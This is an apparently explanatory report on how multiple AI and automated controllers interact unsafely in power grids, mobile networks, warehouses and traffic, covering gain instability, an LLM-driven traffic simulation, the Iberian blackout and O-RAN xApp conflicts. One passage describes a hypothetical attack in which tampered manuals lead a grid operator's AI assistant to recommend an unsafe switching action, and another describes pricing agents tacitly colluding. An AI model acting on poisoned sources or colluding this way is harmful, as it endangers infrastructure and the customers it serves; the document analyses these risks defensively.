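# Safety and trust when several AI systems interact in industry and infrastructure

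## What does it mean for AI systems to interact in industry and infrastructure?

An electricity feeder is the line that carries power from a substation to a group of customers. Suppose one feeder supplies a depot of electric vans, a large battery and a factory, each with an AI system from a different supplier. The depot's system decides when the vans charge. The battery's system buys electricity when it is cheap and sells it when it is expensive, and the factory's system schedules the furnaces for cheaper hours. Nobody designed the three systems to work together, and they may never exchange a message, but they affect one another because they share the line and respond to the same prices. If electricity becomes cheap at one in the morning, all three may start to draw power then. Whether the line then overloads depends on their combined load, which none of the three systems has the data to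 calculate.

Such an overload would be an interaction failure, which is harm that arises from how systems affect one another even though each meets its own specification. Most research on the safety of AI agents has looked at one agent at a time. Gradient Institute's *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), a study for the Australian government, instead starts from the premise that agents that are each safe and reliable can still form an unsafe and unreliable system.

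### Controllers, AI systems and safety

A controller measures something, compares it with a target and acts to close the gap. A household thermostat, for example, changes the temperature of a room and then measures the new temperature. This cycle of action and measurement is a feedback loop. Many industrial controllers are conventional automation, meaning they follow fixed rules written by people and do not learn.

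An AI system may be a learned controller, whose behaviour comes from training and not from written rules. It may also be an optimiser that adapts to data, such as a charging scheduler that revises its forecast every day, or a language-model agent, software in which a large language model (the kind of model behind chatbots) plans and carries out actions towards a goal. Official usage is often wider. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written by nine agencies from seven countries, including the US cybersecurity agency CISA, covers the computers and networks that monitor and control physical equipment, known as operational technology. It counts even ladder logic, the fixed rules inside many factory controllers, as AI without machine learning, so a plant said to "use AI" may run only fixed rules.

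When several AI systems run together, they can show collective behaviour, a pattern that none of them produces alone. Suppose a depot charges faster when the line voltage is high, and a battery on the same line discharges when the voltage is low. With certain delays between measurement and action, the two can push the voltage up and down all night, even though either one would settle if it ran alone.

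Safety, security and trust are easy to confuse. CISA and its partners use "safety" to mean only physical safety, or whether equipment can injure people or damage property. Security concerns who can read, alter or block access to information and the systems that hold it. Trust is a relation in which one party relies on another's identity, data or commands without checking everything itself. On the feeder, an intruder could breach security by copying the battery's records for a year without endangering anybody. The battery could also report over an encrypted link, with genuine credentials, that it is half full when it is empty, because a worn sensor has misread its charge. A depot that trusts the figure will make a bad plan even though nobody has breached security.

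### Four kinds of coupling

Two systems are coupled when one system's action changes what the other senses, needs or earns. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) describes the environment as a shared space in which one agent's actions become another's observations. In industry, systems are coupled through the physical process, shared resources, messages and prices.

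Machines that share a physical process can disturb each other without a data link. On the feeder, every extra kilowatt that the depot draws slightly lowers the voltage at the factory. The same thing happens on the scale of a continent. In May 2026, NERC, which oversees the reliability of the North American grid, issued a Level 3 alert, its strongest kind, on the risk from large computing loads (NERC, 2026). Such loads had dropped away or oscillated within seconds, too fast for control-room staff to do much. These events are evidence that machines can affect each other through the grid, but they provide little evidence about AI control, because the grid responds to the electrical load regardless of what software runs inside the building.

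Systems also compete for limited resources, such as floor space, radio spectrum or the capacity of a line. When Amazon opened its warehouse in Shreveport, Louisiana, Fortune (2024) reported that it was the company's first with eight different robot systems. In such a building, a mobile robot waiting in an aisle for a free workstation keeps the robots behind it from using the aisle, even if it is following its instructions exactly.

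People usually think first of messages, where one system sends a forecast, order or warning and another acts on it. Gradient Institute gives the example of a purchasing agent negotiating with a supplier's delivery agent. Messages can also travel indirectly. In *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026) describe a hypothetical scenario in which a grid operator's AI assistant reads manuals, incident tickets and vendor notices. An attacker tampers with one of these sources, and the assistant recommends a switching action that looks reasonable but is unsafe. An operator under time pressure accepts it, and other tools then reuse the same wrong information. The scenario shows that systems can affect each other through a shared document, even without a direct connection.

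Prices link systems that may have no other connection. The cheap hour on the feeder is one example. The price would still link the depot and the factory if they were in different towns, but the strain would then fall on the wider grid. In an illustration from Gradient Institute, one seller's agent raises the price of an item by a dollar, a rival's agent matches the increase, and both keep raising their prices because neither undercuts the other. The agents do this only by watching each other's prices, without communicating.

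A firewall between the depot and the factory blocks messages, but the two sites can still affect each other through the voltage, the capacity of the line and the tariff. These effects can also be harder to trace, because messages can leave a log while a drop in voltage includes no record of who caused it.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

The couplings describe how one system reaches another. What goes wrong also depends on what each system is trying to achieve, and Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, sort failures on that basis:

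- Miscoordination: agents share a goal and still fail to reach it, often because they choose incompatible ways of getting there. Driving on the left and driving on the right are both safe conventions until they meet.
- Conflict: agents have different goals that partly overlap, and they end up with an outcome that could have been better for at least one of them and worse for none.
- Collusion: agents cooperate where everyone else needs them to compete, as in a market.

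All three could happen on the feeder. An overload would be miscoordination if one company owned the depot, the battery and the factory and wanted only the lowest total bill, but conflict if they had three owners and each sought only its own cheap electricity. Collusion would require competitors, such as several batteries whose systems learn to hold back power in the evening because the others do too and the price stays high. Economists call this tacit collusion because the competitors react to one another without making an agreement.

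Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to decrease as AI systems get better at communicating and at predicting one another. But conflict and collusion may get worse, because they stem from the systems' goals, and a more capable system pursues its goals more effectively.

### Where AI acts and where it advises

How much of this is already possible depends on how many AI systems can act directly on equipment. If a system can only give advice, a person has to carry it out and may reject a bad recommendation. This check helps, but it won't catch every bad recommendation, as the tired operator in the grid scenario suggests.

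In electric power, AI is mostly used to advise staff. According to T&D World's *Deloitte: Utilities Increasing AI, Geospatial Investments to Strengthen Grid Resilience*, Deloitte's April 2026 survey of executives at 60 investor-owned US utilities found that the most mature uses are inspecting equipment, monitoring its condition, detecting faults early and managing outages. The analyst firm Verdantix, in *Market Insight*, finds adoption growing in forecasting and planning but limited in real-time autonomous control. AI tools in the control room also support staff. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) describes machine learning as a source of recommendations for the Texas grid operator's staff, and a tool from the Electric Power Research Institute, EPRI (2026), sorts and summarises alarms. In planning, *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers*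 (2026) presents a first step towards language-model agents that run grid simulations under human oversight.

One obstacle to going further is that utilities cannot always audit the AI systems they already have. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) cites an expert as saying that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it did and why. If that is right for a single system, it would be difficult to investigate two that affected each other. In a survey by S&P Global, energy companies and utilities also reported terminating 34% of the AI projects they had begun in the past year and successfully deploying 37%.

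The surveys of utilities describe what utilities run, so they would miss the three systems on the feeder, which belong to the utility's customers.

Telecoms has gone further towards letting AI act. During a winter storm in January 2026, T-Mobile's autonomous network made around 30,000 antenna adjustments to keep customers connected, according to the company's technology chief, quoted in Fierce Network's *Telcos pick up the pace to Level 4 autonomous networks*. The industry association TM Forum grades autonomy from 0 (manual) to 5 (full). At Level 4, the software observes, analyses, decides and acts, but people still help set the goal. In June 2026, the Australian network company NBN Co and its supplier Ericsson received Level 4 validation for one task, handling weather that bends radio signals. An AI agent predicts the loss of quality, finds the cause and carries out the fix, with no human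 step in the standard procedure (Telecoms Tech News, 2026).

TM Forum had awarded 40 of these validations to 17 operators by June, and each covers one kind of task in one part of a network. A neighbouring task may run on different software at a different level, and neither task's validation covers the interactions between the two.

Figures for whole companies conflict. TM Forum places most operators between Levels 2 and 3, and 21% of its respondents put their company at Level 3 or above, up from 19% a year earlier. Fierce Network cites a study by the consultancy Accenture that puts 79% of operators at Level 0 or 1. The IBM Institute for Business Value, working with TM Forum, reports an average of 1.9, which falls in between. The conflict may be partly due to how levels are assessed, since TM Forum itself found its evaluation tool too subjective. It seems safe to conclude that AI acts on some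 live mobile networks, in selected tasks, and that the averages deserve little weight.

Warehouses are the clearest case of many machines under AI control. Amazon's DeepFleet model coordinates the movements of the company's robots, and Digital Commerce 360 (2025) reported in July 2025 that Amazon had deployed its millionth robot. Amazon says another of its systems, Sequoia, directs thousands of mobile robots and a set of robotic arms to bring goods to workers. Amazon owns all of this and can inspect, test and change any part, whereas no single party has that authority over the feeder, which has three owners and three suppliers. Hammond and colleagues gave automated warehouses as their example of a highly controlled setting that avoids the most severe multi-agent risks.

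Factories and transport are harder to describe with numbers. CISA and its partners note that some modern factory controllers run small trained models, which detect anomalies, balance loads or hold a process in a known safe state. They say most AI is used further from the machinery, to predict maintenance and support operators' decisions, and that language models are mainly used in business networks. On the roads, driverless taxis steer and brake on their own. Cisco's *2026 State of Industrial AI Report for Utilities* (2026) predicts that many organisations will move from pilots to production this year, but this is a vendor's forecast and does not separate AI that acts from AI that advises. The most important figure would be the number of sites where AI systems from different suppliers act on the same equipment, but none of the figures above measures this for any sector.

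CISA and its partners advise operators to limit AI's active control of equipment when no human is in the loop, because problems can escalate before staff notice them. They also say language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in operational technology.

### Why older automation counts as evidence

Since AI systems that act on shared equipment are fairly new, most of the real accidents involve conventional automation. These accidents are still relevant because a coupling does not depend on how a controller reaches its decision. The voltage on the feeder drops by the same amount whether a timer, a written rule or a neural network switches on the chargers. An accident between two conventional controllers shows that a disturbance can pass between them and how far it can travel, but not how often AI systems would cause a similar one.

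Engineers can work out how a conventional controller will respond to a given input by reading its rules, but a trained model has no such rules to read. Its accuracy can also decline when the plant no longer resembles the training data. If the model keeps learning in operation, it adapts to the systems it interacts with, so a test of the combined systems may be out of date within months.

Language models make these interactions even less predictable. Developers usually build some randomness into their output, so the same input can produce different responses. Agents built on them can also compose new sequences of actions, call outside tools and change tactics while they run, as Al-Refai and colleagues point out, and small errors can spread as one agent passes its output to the next. Thapa and colleagues add that problems can spread between companies with no physical link, because both may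 depend on the same model or data supplier.

Gradient Institute describes the risks of interacting AI systems as entirely new in one place, but in another judges that none of the failures is entirely new, only faster, larger and harder for people to catch in time. The second position is easier to defend, because tacit collusion and the overuse of shared resources have long histories in human markets, and control engineers knew that controllers can destabilise each other well before industrial plants used machine learning.

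## How can controllers that are stable alone become unstable together?

A controller is stable if the error it measures shrinks after a disturbance and stays small. Controllers that are stable on their own can become unstable when they operate together, even if none of them is faulty.

### Combined gain

Suppose the voltage on the feeder is 8 volts above its target, and a battery's control system at each step removes half of the error it measures. The error falls to 4 volts, then 2, then 1. If a neighbour installs an identical battery, both systems measure 8 volts and each removes 4, so the error disappears in one step and the second battery looks like an improvement.

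With a third battery, the systems together remove 12 volts when the excess is 8, which leaves the voltage 4 volts too low. The voltage still settles, because each overshoot is half the size of the last. With four batteries, the voltage goes from 8 volts too high to 8 volts too low and back again, and never settles. With five, the error grows with each correction, from 8 volts to −12, then 18, then −27.

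If each of n controllers corrects a fraction k of the same error, every step multiplies the error by (1 − nk). The error shrinks only if this factor lies between −1 and 1, so the combined gain, nk, must stay below 2. If the controllers correct different fractions, the sum of those fractions must stay below 2. One battery has a gain of 0.5, well within the limit. Its supplier could test it alone for a year without finding the problem, which appears only when enough batteries correct the same error.

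The instability also depends on all the batteries acting at once. If the five took turns, each measuring the error that remained after the previous one acted, every turn would halve the error and a full round would reduce it to a quarter of a volt.

Dividing each controller's correction by n, the number of batteries on the line, restores stability if one company owns all the batteries. If they have separate owners, n changes whenever a customer buys another battery, and no battery has a sensor that counts the others.

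### What delay does

The batteries above act on fresh measurements, but real ones act on slightly old data because sensors, networks and computation take time. If the measurement is one step old, each controller corrects an error that the others may already have removed. Both cases in the table start at 8 volts, with k = 0.5.

| Batteries | Error with a fresh measurement (volts) | Error with a measurement one step old (volts) |
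|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8, 4, 2, 1: settles | 8, 4, 0, −2, −2, −1: settles after an overshoot |
| 2 | 8, 0: gone | 8, 0, −8, −8, 0, 8: swings for ever |
| 3 | 8, −4, 2, −1: settles | 8, −4, −16, −10, 14, 29: grows |
| 4 | 8, −8, 8, −8: swings for ever | 8, −8, −24, −8, 40: grows |
| 5 | 8, −12, 18, −27: grows | 8, −12, −32, −2, 78: grows |

One step of delay halves the limit on the combined gain, from 2 to 1. Two steps lower it to about 0.62 and three to about 0.45, so with three steps of delay even a single battery with a gain of 0.5 is unstable. A network upgrade that slows the data, or an AI model that takes longer to compute its answer, can therefore destabilise a group of controllers even if their decision rules stay the same.

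The example is much simpler than a real feeder, where batteries have limited power and voltage differs along the line, but an engineer would check the same sum. A learned controller has no setting that gives k, so the engineer has to measure it, and the value may differ between mild and severe disturbances.

### Disturbances that grow down a line

The batteries all respond to the same error. In a line of vehicles, each vehicle responds only to the one ahead, and a different kind of instability appears.

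Suppose a car's speed control is stable in the ordinary sense, meaning that the gap to the car ahead returns to its target if that car drives steadily. Now the car ahead slows by 1 km/h and recovers. If the following car reacts a little late, it must brake a little harder and slows by perhaps 1.05 km/h. The next car responds to that larger dip and adds another 5%. If every car does the same, the dip grows to about 11.5 km/h after 50 cars (1.05^50). If each car instead passed on 95% of the dip, less than 0.1 km/h would remain after 50 cars.

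Engineers call a line of vehicles or machines "string stable" if a disturbance, whether a slow drift or a quick jolt, does not grow as it passes from one member to the next. The line could be a row of conveyors that each adjust their pace to the one before. A trial with a few vehicles is a poor test of string stability because growth of 5% per car amounts to only 16% after three cars, which is easy to mistake for noise.

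If the line forms a ring, the disturbance comes back to where it started and goes round again. In a 2008 experiment, Yuki Sugiyama and colleagues asked 22 people to drive at about 30 km/h around a 230-metre circular track. Stop-and-go waves formed even though there was no bottleneck and nobody did anything unusual.

### Twenty-two language-model drivers

Qi and Guan (2026), in *Sustained Heterogeneity*, simulated the Sugiyama ring with a language model driving every car. The ring was 230 metres long and held 22 cars, with about 6 metres between them. Every half second, each model received its car's speed, the gap to the car ahead, that car's speed and brake light, and a five-second history. It then wrote out its reasoning and returned a change in target speed of up to 2 metres per second (m/s) either way. The cars could not communicate. Ordinary code turned each decision into acceleration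 and could override it with harder braking if the gap became dangerous. Each run lasted 300 simulated seconds and required 13,200 decisions.

For comparison, Qi and Guan ran the same ring with the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard formula that sets a car's acceleration from its speed, its gap to the car ahead and how fast it is closing that gap. That fleet averaged 7.81 m/s (28 km/h), and the standard deviation of its speeds, a measure of their spread, was below 0.001 m/s. The language-model fleet averaged 5.44 m/s (20 km/h), with a standard deviation of 2.12 m/s. Its waves moved backwards around the ring at about 19 km/h, close to the 20 km/h in the human experiment.

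Six further sets of runs tested other explanations for the waves.

| Fleet | Spread of speeds (m/s) |
|---|---|
| Language model, usual settings | 2.12 |
| Rule alone | under 0.001 |
| Rule, with random jolts to the acceleration | 0.157 |
| Rule, with random jolts that last about half a second | 0.366 |
| Rule, with different following distances for different cars | under 0.001 |
| Rule, with a half-second delay | under 0.001 |
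| A different following rule, worst run | 0.035 |
| Language model, from low to high randomness | 1.97 to 2.18 |

Traffic can be slow without being unstable. The delayed fleet averaged 5.56 m/s, almost as slow as the language-model fleet, but every car drove at the same speed. In the last row, Qi and Guan varied the temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is. Raising it ninefold barely changed the waves.

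Other runs mixed the two kinds of driver to find how many model-driven cars it took to cause a jam. With two model-driven cars out of 22, traffic flowed in all three runs. With four, 3 of 10 runs jammed. With five, 6 of 11 jammed, and with six, all 10 did. The runs fell into two clear groups, with mean speeds either above 7.88 m/s or below 7.53 m/s. At five cars the outcome depended on chance alone, so a tester who ran the simulation once would have had nearly even odds of seeing smooth traffic and approving the fleet.

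The threshold share of model-driven cars was higher when there was more space between cars. With 18 cars on the same track, it rose to between a third and a half. With 14 cars, it was between 64% and 79%. With 10 cars and 18.5 metres between them, traffic kept flowing even when the model drove every car.

### What made small differences large?

The model's output included its reasoning, so Qi and Guan could look for the start of a wave. Ten seconds into one run, three neighbouring cars were driving at 8.3 m/s, with gaps of 5.47, 5.21 and 5.01 metres. The model slowed the first two by 0.1 m/s and sped up the third, which had the smallest gap, by 0.5 m/s. The explanation given for the third car was that it should reach its target speed while keeping a safe distance. The explanations for all three instructions sound sensible. In 18% of the decision cycles in that run, at least one pair of cars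 in similar positions received opposite instructions.

These differences start out tiny. In a run where every car began at the same speed, the target speeds half a second later differed by about 0.06 m/s. Qi and Guan propose that the braking layer then did much of the damage:

1. Slightly different target speeds let some cars creep up on the car ahead. In the most affected case, the gap shrank from 5.83 to 4.35 metres in about five seconds.
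2. The short gap triggered the braking rules. That car braked at 2.32 m/s² while the model's target was still 8.33 m/s, the full intended speed.
3. The car behind now faced a sudden slowdown and had to brake too, and the braking travelled backwards as a wave.

A braking rule does nothing while the gap is large enough and brakes sharply once it is too small, so it can turn a drift of a few centimetres per second into a stop. The model and the braking layer together produce a jam, even though the model keeps what looks like a safe distance and the braking layer prevents a crash.

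This account is plausible, but the evidence for the braking layer's part is weak. Qi and Guan linked 92% of hard-braking events to the model and the braking rules acting together, but did not establish which acted first. They also ran the fleet once at each of three levels of protection. Full protection produced a spread of 2.11 m/s and no collisions, softer protection 1.98 m/s and 84 collisions, and minimal protection 3.00 m/s and 7,848 collisions. If the braking layer were the main amplifier, weakening it should have calmed the traffic, and it did not. However, these runs don't settle the question, because the ordinary braking rules may have stayed in place. The supplement describes the weakened part as a separate last resort, which slows a car to 0.5 m/s when the gap falls below 0.2 metres.

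### How far the ring-road result reaches

In the simulation, the model-driven fleet jammed and the rule-driven fleet did not, and the difference was so large that it is hard to dispute. Qi and Guan also argue that they have found a new mechanism, "sustained heterogeneity", in which the model keeps adding differences between cars at every decision, but the control experiments do not show this.

One reason is that the comparison rule is extremely stable. Qi and Guan estimate that a car following it in free-flowing traffic passes on only about 18% of a slow disturbance to the car behind, so almost nothing is left after three cars. Adding noise to such a fleet tests only whether noise can destabilize a very stable rule, not what happens when a driver reacts late and then brakes hard, which is the usual cause of string instability. The delay control was meant to cover this case, but it also enlarged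 the minimum gap between cars, which steadies traffic, and Qi and Guan acknowledge that it does not separate the two effects. A further run with the same delay and the original gap also stayed stable, which partly addresses this, but it still used the very stable rule.

The prompt may matter more than the controls suggest. It described a smooth driver with half a second of reaction delay, who notices the brake light ahead but does "not always brake hard in response", and who keeps creeping forward when traffic slows. A person who followed those instructions would probably amplify disturbances too. Because every model-driven car received the same prompt, it is impossible to tell how much of the jam came from the language model and how much from the driving style in the prompt. A fairer control would replace the language model with a simple rule that reacts equally late, while keeping the same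 half-second cycle and braking code.

The temperature test also doesn't rule out chance in the model's output as the trigger. In an unstable system, the size of the waves depends on the system and hardly at all on the size of the first disturbance. Ordinary instability would therefore produce waves of about the same size at a lower temperature, even if chance set them off.

It is unclear how far these results carry over to real roads. They all come from one small model, GLM-4-Flash, prompted in Chinese, and most settings had only three runs. When 27% of cars were model-driven, all 10 runs jammed on the short ring, but none of three runs jammed on a ring twice as long with 44 cars at the same spacing. The longer ring had more rule-driven cars on each lap to absorb the wave. Qi and Guan suggest that one language-model car in four is enough to destabilise dense city traffic, but their result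 on the longer ring is a good reason to doubt that number. Also, a wave on an open road eventually passes the last car, whereas on a ring it can keep circulating.

The simulated traffic may also have been easier to control than real traffic. Qi and Guan estimate that a 300-second run took 10 to 15 hours to compute, so the simulation must have paused to wait for the model's answers. Real cars would keep moving, and the battery calculation suggests that such a delay could make the system unstable.

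The evidence still supports the narrower finding that careful reasoning in every car did not produce stable traffic, and that a fleet can look safe with five such drivers but jam every time with six.

### The Iberian blackout

On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all their power at 12:33 p.m. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, set up a panel of 49 specialists from grid operators and regulators to find out why. The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) describes the blackout as the first in Europe caused by voltage that was too high.

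Voltage on a grid depends on reactive power, the part of the power flow that moves back and forth between equipment without delivering energy. Supplying reactive power raises the voltage nearby, and absorbing it lowers the voltage. Grid operators balance supply and absorption with generators and shunt reactors, which are large coils used only to absorb reactive power.

The trouble began with two oscillations. From 12:03 to 12:08, power and voltage in Iberia swung 0.63 times a second, driven by a converter, a device that connects solar plants and similar sources to the grid. From 12:19 to 12:22, large regions of the European grid swung against each other more slowly, at 0.2 times a second. Following their shared protocol, operators in Spain and France cut exports from Spain to France and reconnected lines inside Spain (11 lines, according to *Effect of Transmission Line Switching on Damping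 of Interarea Modes* (2026)). Both oscillations died out.

The same actions raised the voltage. A high-voltage line supplies reactive power whenever it is switched on, and it consumes less of that power when it carries less current. Spain now had more lines in service and was exporting less power. Operators had also disconnected some shunt reactors when the voltage dipped during the oscillations, and at 12:32 only about 58% of the reactors' capacity was in use. The voltage was still within limits.

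The rest took less than 90 seconds. The times and amounts below come from ENTSO-E, Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* and, for the last row, the trade publication Digital Substation.

| Time | Event | Generation lost |
|---|---|---|
| 12:32:00 to 12:32:48 | Large renewable plants reduce their output | about 500 MW |
| Same period | Small wind and solar units ramp down or disconnect | 208 MW |
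| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects | 355 MW |
| 12:33:16 | Two substations near Badajoz lose solar plants | 727 MW |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants disconnect in several provinces | 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Iberia begins to fall out of step with the rest of Europe | |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect | |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France disconnects | |
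| 12:33:29 | The blackout is complete | |

When a grid loses generation, its frequency usually falls, and the emergency plans in both countries were built mainly for that. The plans worked as designed but could not stop a collapse driven by voltage.

The 500 MW cut at the start matters because those plants ran at a fixed power factor, so they absorbed reactive power in proportion to their output, whatever the voltage. *The Iberian Blackout* (Albustami and Taha, 2025) calculates that a plant at a typical setting absorbs about 0.2 megavolt-amperes reactive (MVAr) for each megawatt it generates. The cut therefore removed about 100 MVAr of absorption from a grid whose voltage was already rising. Spanish rules at the time required the plants to run this way. Some conventional power stations, which were supposed to adjust to the voltage, also absorbed less reactive power than they should have.

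Overvoltage protection then began disconnecting generators, as it does when the voltage becomes high enough to damage equipment. The plants behind the Granada transformer were absorbing 165 MVAr of reactive power when they disconnected, so losing them raised the voltage for the rest of the grid. Other plants then reached their own limits, and each disconnection removed more absorption. Albustami and Taha describe two opposing feedback loops. Voltage control is negative feedback, which responds to a rise by lowering the voltage, while the disconnections are positive feedback, in which a rise causes a further rise.

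A rough calculation shows when the second loop dominates. Suppose each MVAr of lost absorption causes disconnections that remove another r MVAr. If r is 0.5, the losses total twice the first loss and then stop. If r is 1 or more, they continue until there is little left to disconnect. The value of r depends on how many plants are operating just below their voltage limits. In Spain there were many, because the rules allowed the main grid to reach 435 kilovolts in some conditions, compared with 420 elsewhere in Europe, while some generators only had to stay connected up to that same 435. Some plants had protection set to act even earlier, and the grid side of the Granada transformer was at only 417.9 kilovolts when its protection tripped.

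Unlike the five batteries, which corrected too much, Spain's grid had too little correction that was fast enough. Delay contributed to both failures. In Spain, staff had to switch the remaining shunt reactors by hand, and Albustami and Taha cite the panel's finding that manual control was too slow for the final 38 seconds. The panel's simulations suggest that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade.

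The Iberian blackout was not a pure interaction failure, if that means one in which every part met its own specification. The renewable plants followed the rules on reactive power, the operators followed their protocol, and the emergency plans did what their designers intended. But Digital Substation reports that at least ten disconnections broke the applicable requirements. The Spanish grid operator, Red Eléctrica, denies any wrongdoing. Better compliance would have helped, but the rules left almost no margin. *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (UK Energy Research Centre, 2026) notes that the operator had already seen the weakness in the rules for renewable plants and was waiting for regulators to approve a change.

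The panel attributes the blackout to fixed settings, conventional automation, manual switching and regulation, and no part of it to AI. Damián Cortinas, chair of ENTSO-E's board, told reporters that "This isn't about high technology" (Science Media Centre Spain, 2026). Owners of some plants that disconnected before the collapse had no fault recordings, so the panel could not determine why those plants tripped, and imprecise clocks left the exact order of some events uncertain. These gaps are a reason for caution about the details, but they are not evidence that AI was involved.

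Spain has since changed its rules so that renewable plants can respond to voltage. The change took full effect on 17 March 2026, according to trade associations quoted in PV Tech's *Combination of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian blackout, says ENTSO-E report* (2026). It gives the grid the fast correction it lacked, but many more controllers now act on the same voltage, so engineers also have to check their combined gain.

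## What happens when several systems adjust the same equipment?

The batteries in the previous section all corrected the same error, so an engineer could keep them stable by limiting their combined gain. That limit doesn't help if two systems have different targets for the same equipment, or if they change different settings that affect the same result. Mobile networks are a good place to study this problem, because operators can now run control software from several suppliers on the same base stations.

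### Control applications in open mobile networks

Phones connect to a mobile operator's base stations, which together form the operator's radio access network (RAN). The O-RAN Alliance, an industry body, writes specifications that let operators combine equipment and software from different suppliers. The design includes a shared controller platform on which the operator installs small programs called xApps. An xApp reads measurements from the network and changes a setting, such as transmission power or antenna angle, in cycles of 10 milliseconds to one second. Some xApps follow hand-written rules, and others are trained by machine learning.

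An operator might install one supplier's xApp to save energy and another's to speed up downloads. Cinemre, Mahmoodi and Farzaneh (2025) explain in *xApp Conflict Mitigation with Scheduler* that, under the specifications, a learned xApp must be trained and validated offline before installation and cannot be modified afterwards. They add that it is hard to predict which xApps will run together, so those sharing a base station have probably never trained together.

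The O-RAN Alliance distinguishes three kinds of conflict between xApps:

- Direct conflict: two xApps change the same setting. One raises the transmission power to reach phones at the edge of a cell (the area that a base station covers), and the other lowers it to reduce interference with the next cell.
- Indirect conflict: two xApps change different settings that affect the same result. One changes the signal bias that phones apply when they choose between cells, in order to balance the load. The other tilts the antenna to increase capacity. Both changes move the boundary between the cells, so each xApp can undo the other's work without touching its setting.
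- Implicit conflict: two xApps have different settings and different targets, but a hidden dependence links them. One moves users out of a crowded cell into its neighbours. The other has just reduced the neighbours' power to save energy, so the users who move get a poor signal and some lose their connection.

*AI-Powered Conflict Management in Open RAN* (Wadud, Golpayegani and Afraz, 2026) criticises the official definitions for making indirect and implicit conflict hard to tell apart. In practice, the difference depends on what the operator already knows. A typical conflict detector has a table of which settings affect which results. If the table includes the link between a setting and a result, the detector can flag an indirect conflict before either command takes effect. Otherwise the conflict is implicit, and the operator discovers it only when performance drops. Once somebody adds the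 missing link to the table, the detector treats the same conflict as indirect.

The table is probably incomplete. Wadud and colleagues estimate that a single cell has more than 2,000 adjustable settings, and 20 xApps form 190 pairs.

### Two targets for one setting

In *Experimental evaluation of xApp Conflict Mitigation Framework in O-RAN*, Sultana, Adamczyk and colleagues (2025) created a direct conflict between two xApps on a laboratory network with one base station and three phones. The network had two slices, which are shares of radio capacity that an operator reserves for different groups of users. Both xApps followed hand-written rules and reset the slices' sizes every ten seconds. One gave extra capacity to slice A if more phones were using it, and the other always divided the capacity equally.

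With one phone in each slice, both xApps calculated a 50:50 split, and the network was stable. When a second phone joined slice A, the first xApp's formula gave that slice 58% of the capacity, while the other xApp still gave it 50%, and download speeds began to swing. In one run, the speed of the only phone in slice B repeatedly more than doubled and fell back. Its share of capacity changed only between 42% and 50%, too little to explain such a large swing, so the constant reconfiguration may itself have been disruptive.

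Sultana and colleagues then added a rule that rejected the equal-split xApp's command whenever it clashed with the other xApp's. They ran the test ten times with the rule and ten times without it. The rule reduced the standard deviation of the download speed by 78%, from 2.96 to 0.65 megabits per second (Mbps), and the average speed rose slightly, from 14.2 to 15.1 Mbps. But because the rule works by ignoring the equal-split xApp, the operator loses the equal split that xApp was there to provide. A Virginia Tech thesis, *Enabling Experimentation and Evaluation of xApp Direct Conflict Detection and Mitigation* (2025), replaces the fixed priority with weights that a learning system adjusts.

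Another option is to predict what each command would do and choose the better one. *COMIX* (Giannopoulos, Spantideas and colleagues, 2025) tested this with two learned power controllers, or xApps, in a simulated network of three radio units and 12 moving users. Both xApps were trained by reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions and receives a numerical reward for good results. They had the same measurements and possible actions and differed only in their reward, which was based on total data rate for one and data rate per watt for the other.

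When the xApps proposed different power levels, a digital twin (a simulation that stands in for the live network) tested both proposals. A resolver then chose the one that scored better under the operator's policy. Giannopoulos and colleagues compared five policies:

- the highest data rate
- the lowest power
- the highest data rate per watt
- the fewest users below 2 Mbps
- the fewest users below 2 Mbps per watt

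The experiment ran for 200 episodes of 100 steps each and compared each policy with a network that had no resolver, where the last command to arrive took effect. This amounted to choosing an xApp at random.

The resolver reduced power consumption under all five policies. It raised the data rate under the first policy but made little difference to it under the other four. Giannopoulos and colleagues explain that both rewards included the data rate, so even choosing randomly between the two xApps produced a reasonable data rate.

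These savings may be hard to reproduce on a real network. The digital twin was the same software in which the xApps had trained, so its predictions had none of the errors that a model of a real city would have. Cinemre and colleagues also object that testing every proposed command in a twin could take too long for such fast control. In addition, Giannopoulos and colleagues compared the resolver only with random selection. The resolver chose the energy-efficiency xApp in the great majority of cases, so an operator might get most of the saving by running that xApp alone.

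### Two applications with the same goal

Cinemre and colleagues found that xApps can conflict even when they have the same goal. In their simulation of four radio units and 16 users, one xApp set the power and the other assigned blocks of radio spectrum to users. Both were rewarded based on the total data rate. Each trained separately for 100,000 episodes, while the simulation divided the resource it didn't control equally.

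Running the two xApps together lowered the data rate in every scenario. The loss was 5% with light traffic (2 Mbps) and slow users (5 metres per second), and 16% with heavy traffic (8 Mbps) and fast users (45 metres per second). The rate fell because the power xApp sometimes put power into a block that the other xApp had not assigned to any user. At other times, a user received many blocks with very little power.

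Cinemre and colleagues then trained a scheduler, a third learned system that decides which xApps are active based on the traffic and the users' speed. When it could choose only between the two learned xApps, it did better than running both without coordination but worse than running one alone. They then gave it two more options, plain equal splits of power and of spectrum. This version had a higher data rate than every other setup, including either learned xApp alone.

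Adding the two crude rules probably helped so much because each learned xApp had trained alongside an equal split of the other resource. With the rules available, the scheduler could run a learned xApp under the conditions it had trained in. In the first version, switching off an xApp left its last command in force, and the remaining xApp had to work around it.

Training the two xApps together would probably have avoided the conflict, but that is difficult if they belong to competing suppliers.

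### Predicting conflicts from separate tests

If suppliers won't train their xApps together, an operator can at least compare the xApps' behaviour before installing them. *PACIFISTA* (Brach del Prever, D'Oro and colleagues, 2024) describes an early method for this. Each xApp runs alone in a test environment, and its profile is a record of how often it chooses each value of a setting. If one xApp nearly always assigns a few blocks of spectrum and another nearly always assigns many, their profiles barely overlap and the method predicts a severe conflict. The operator receives a severity score between 0 and 1 for each pair, and a list of xApps that can run together at an acceptable level of conflict.

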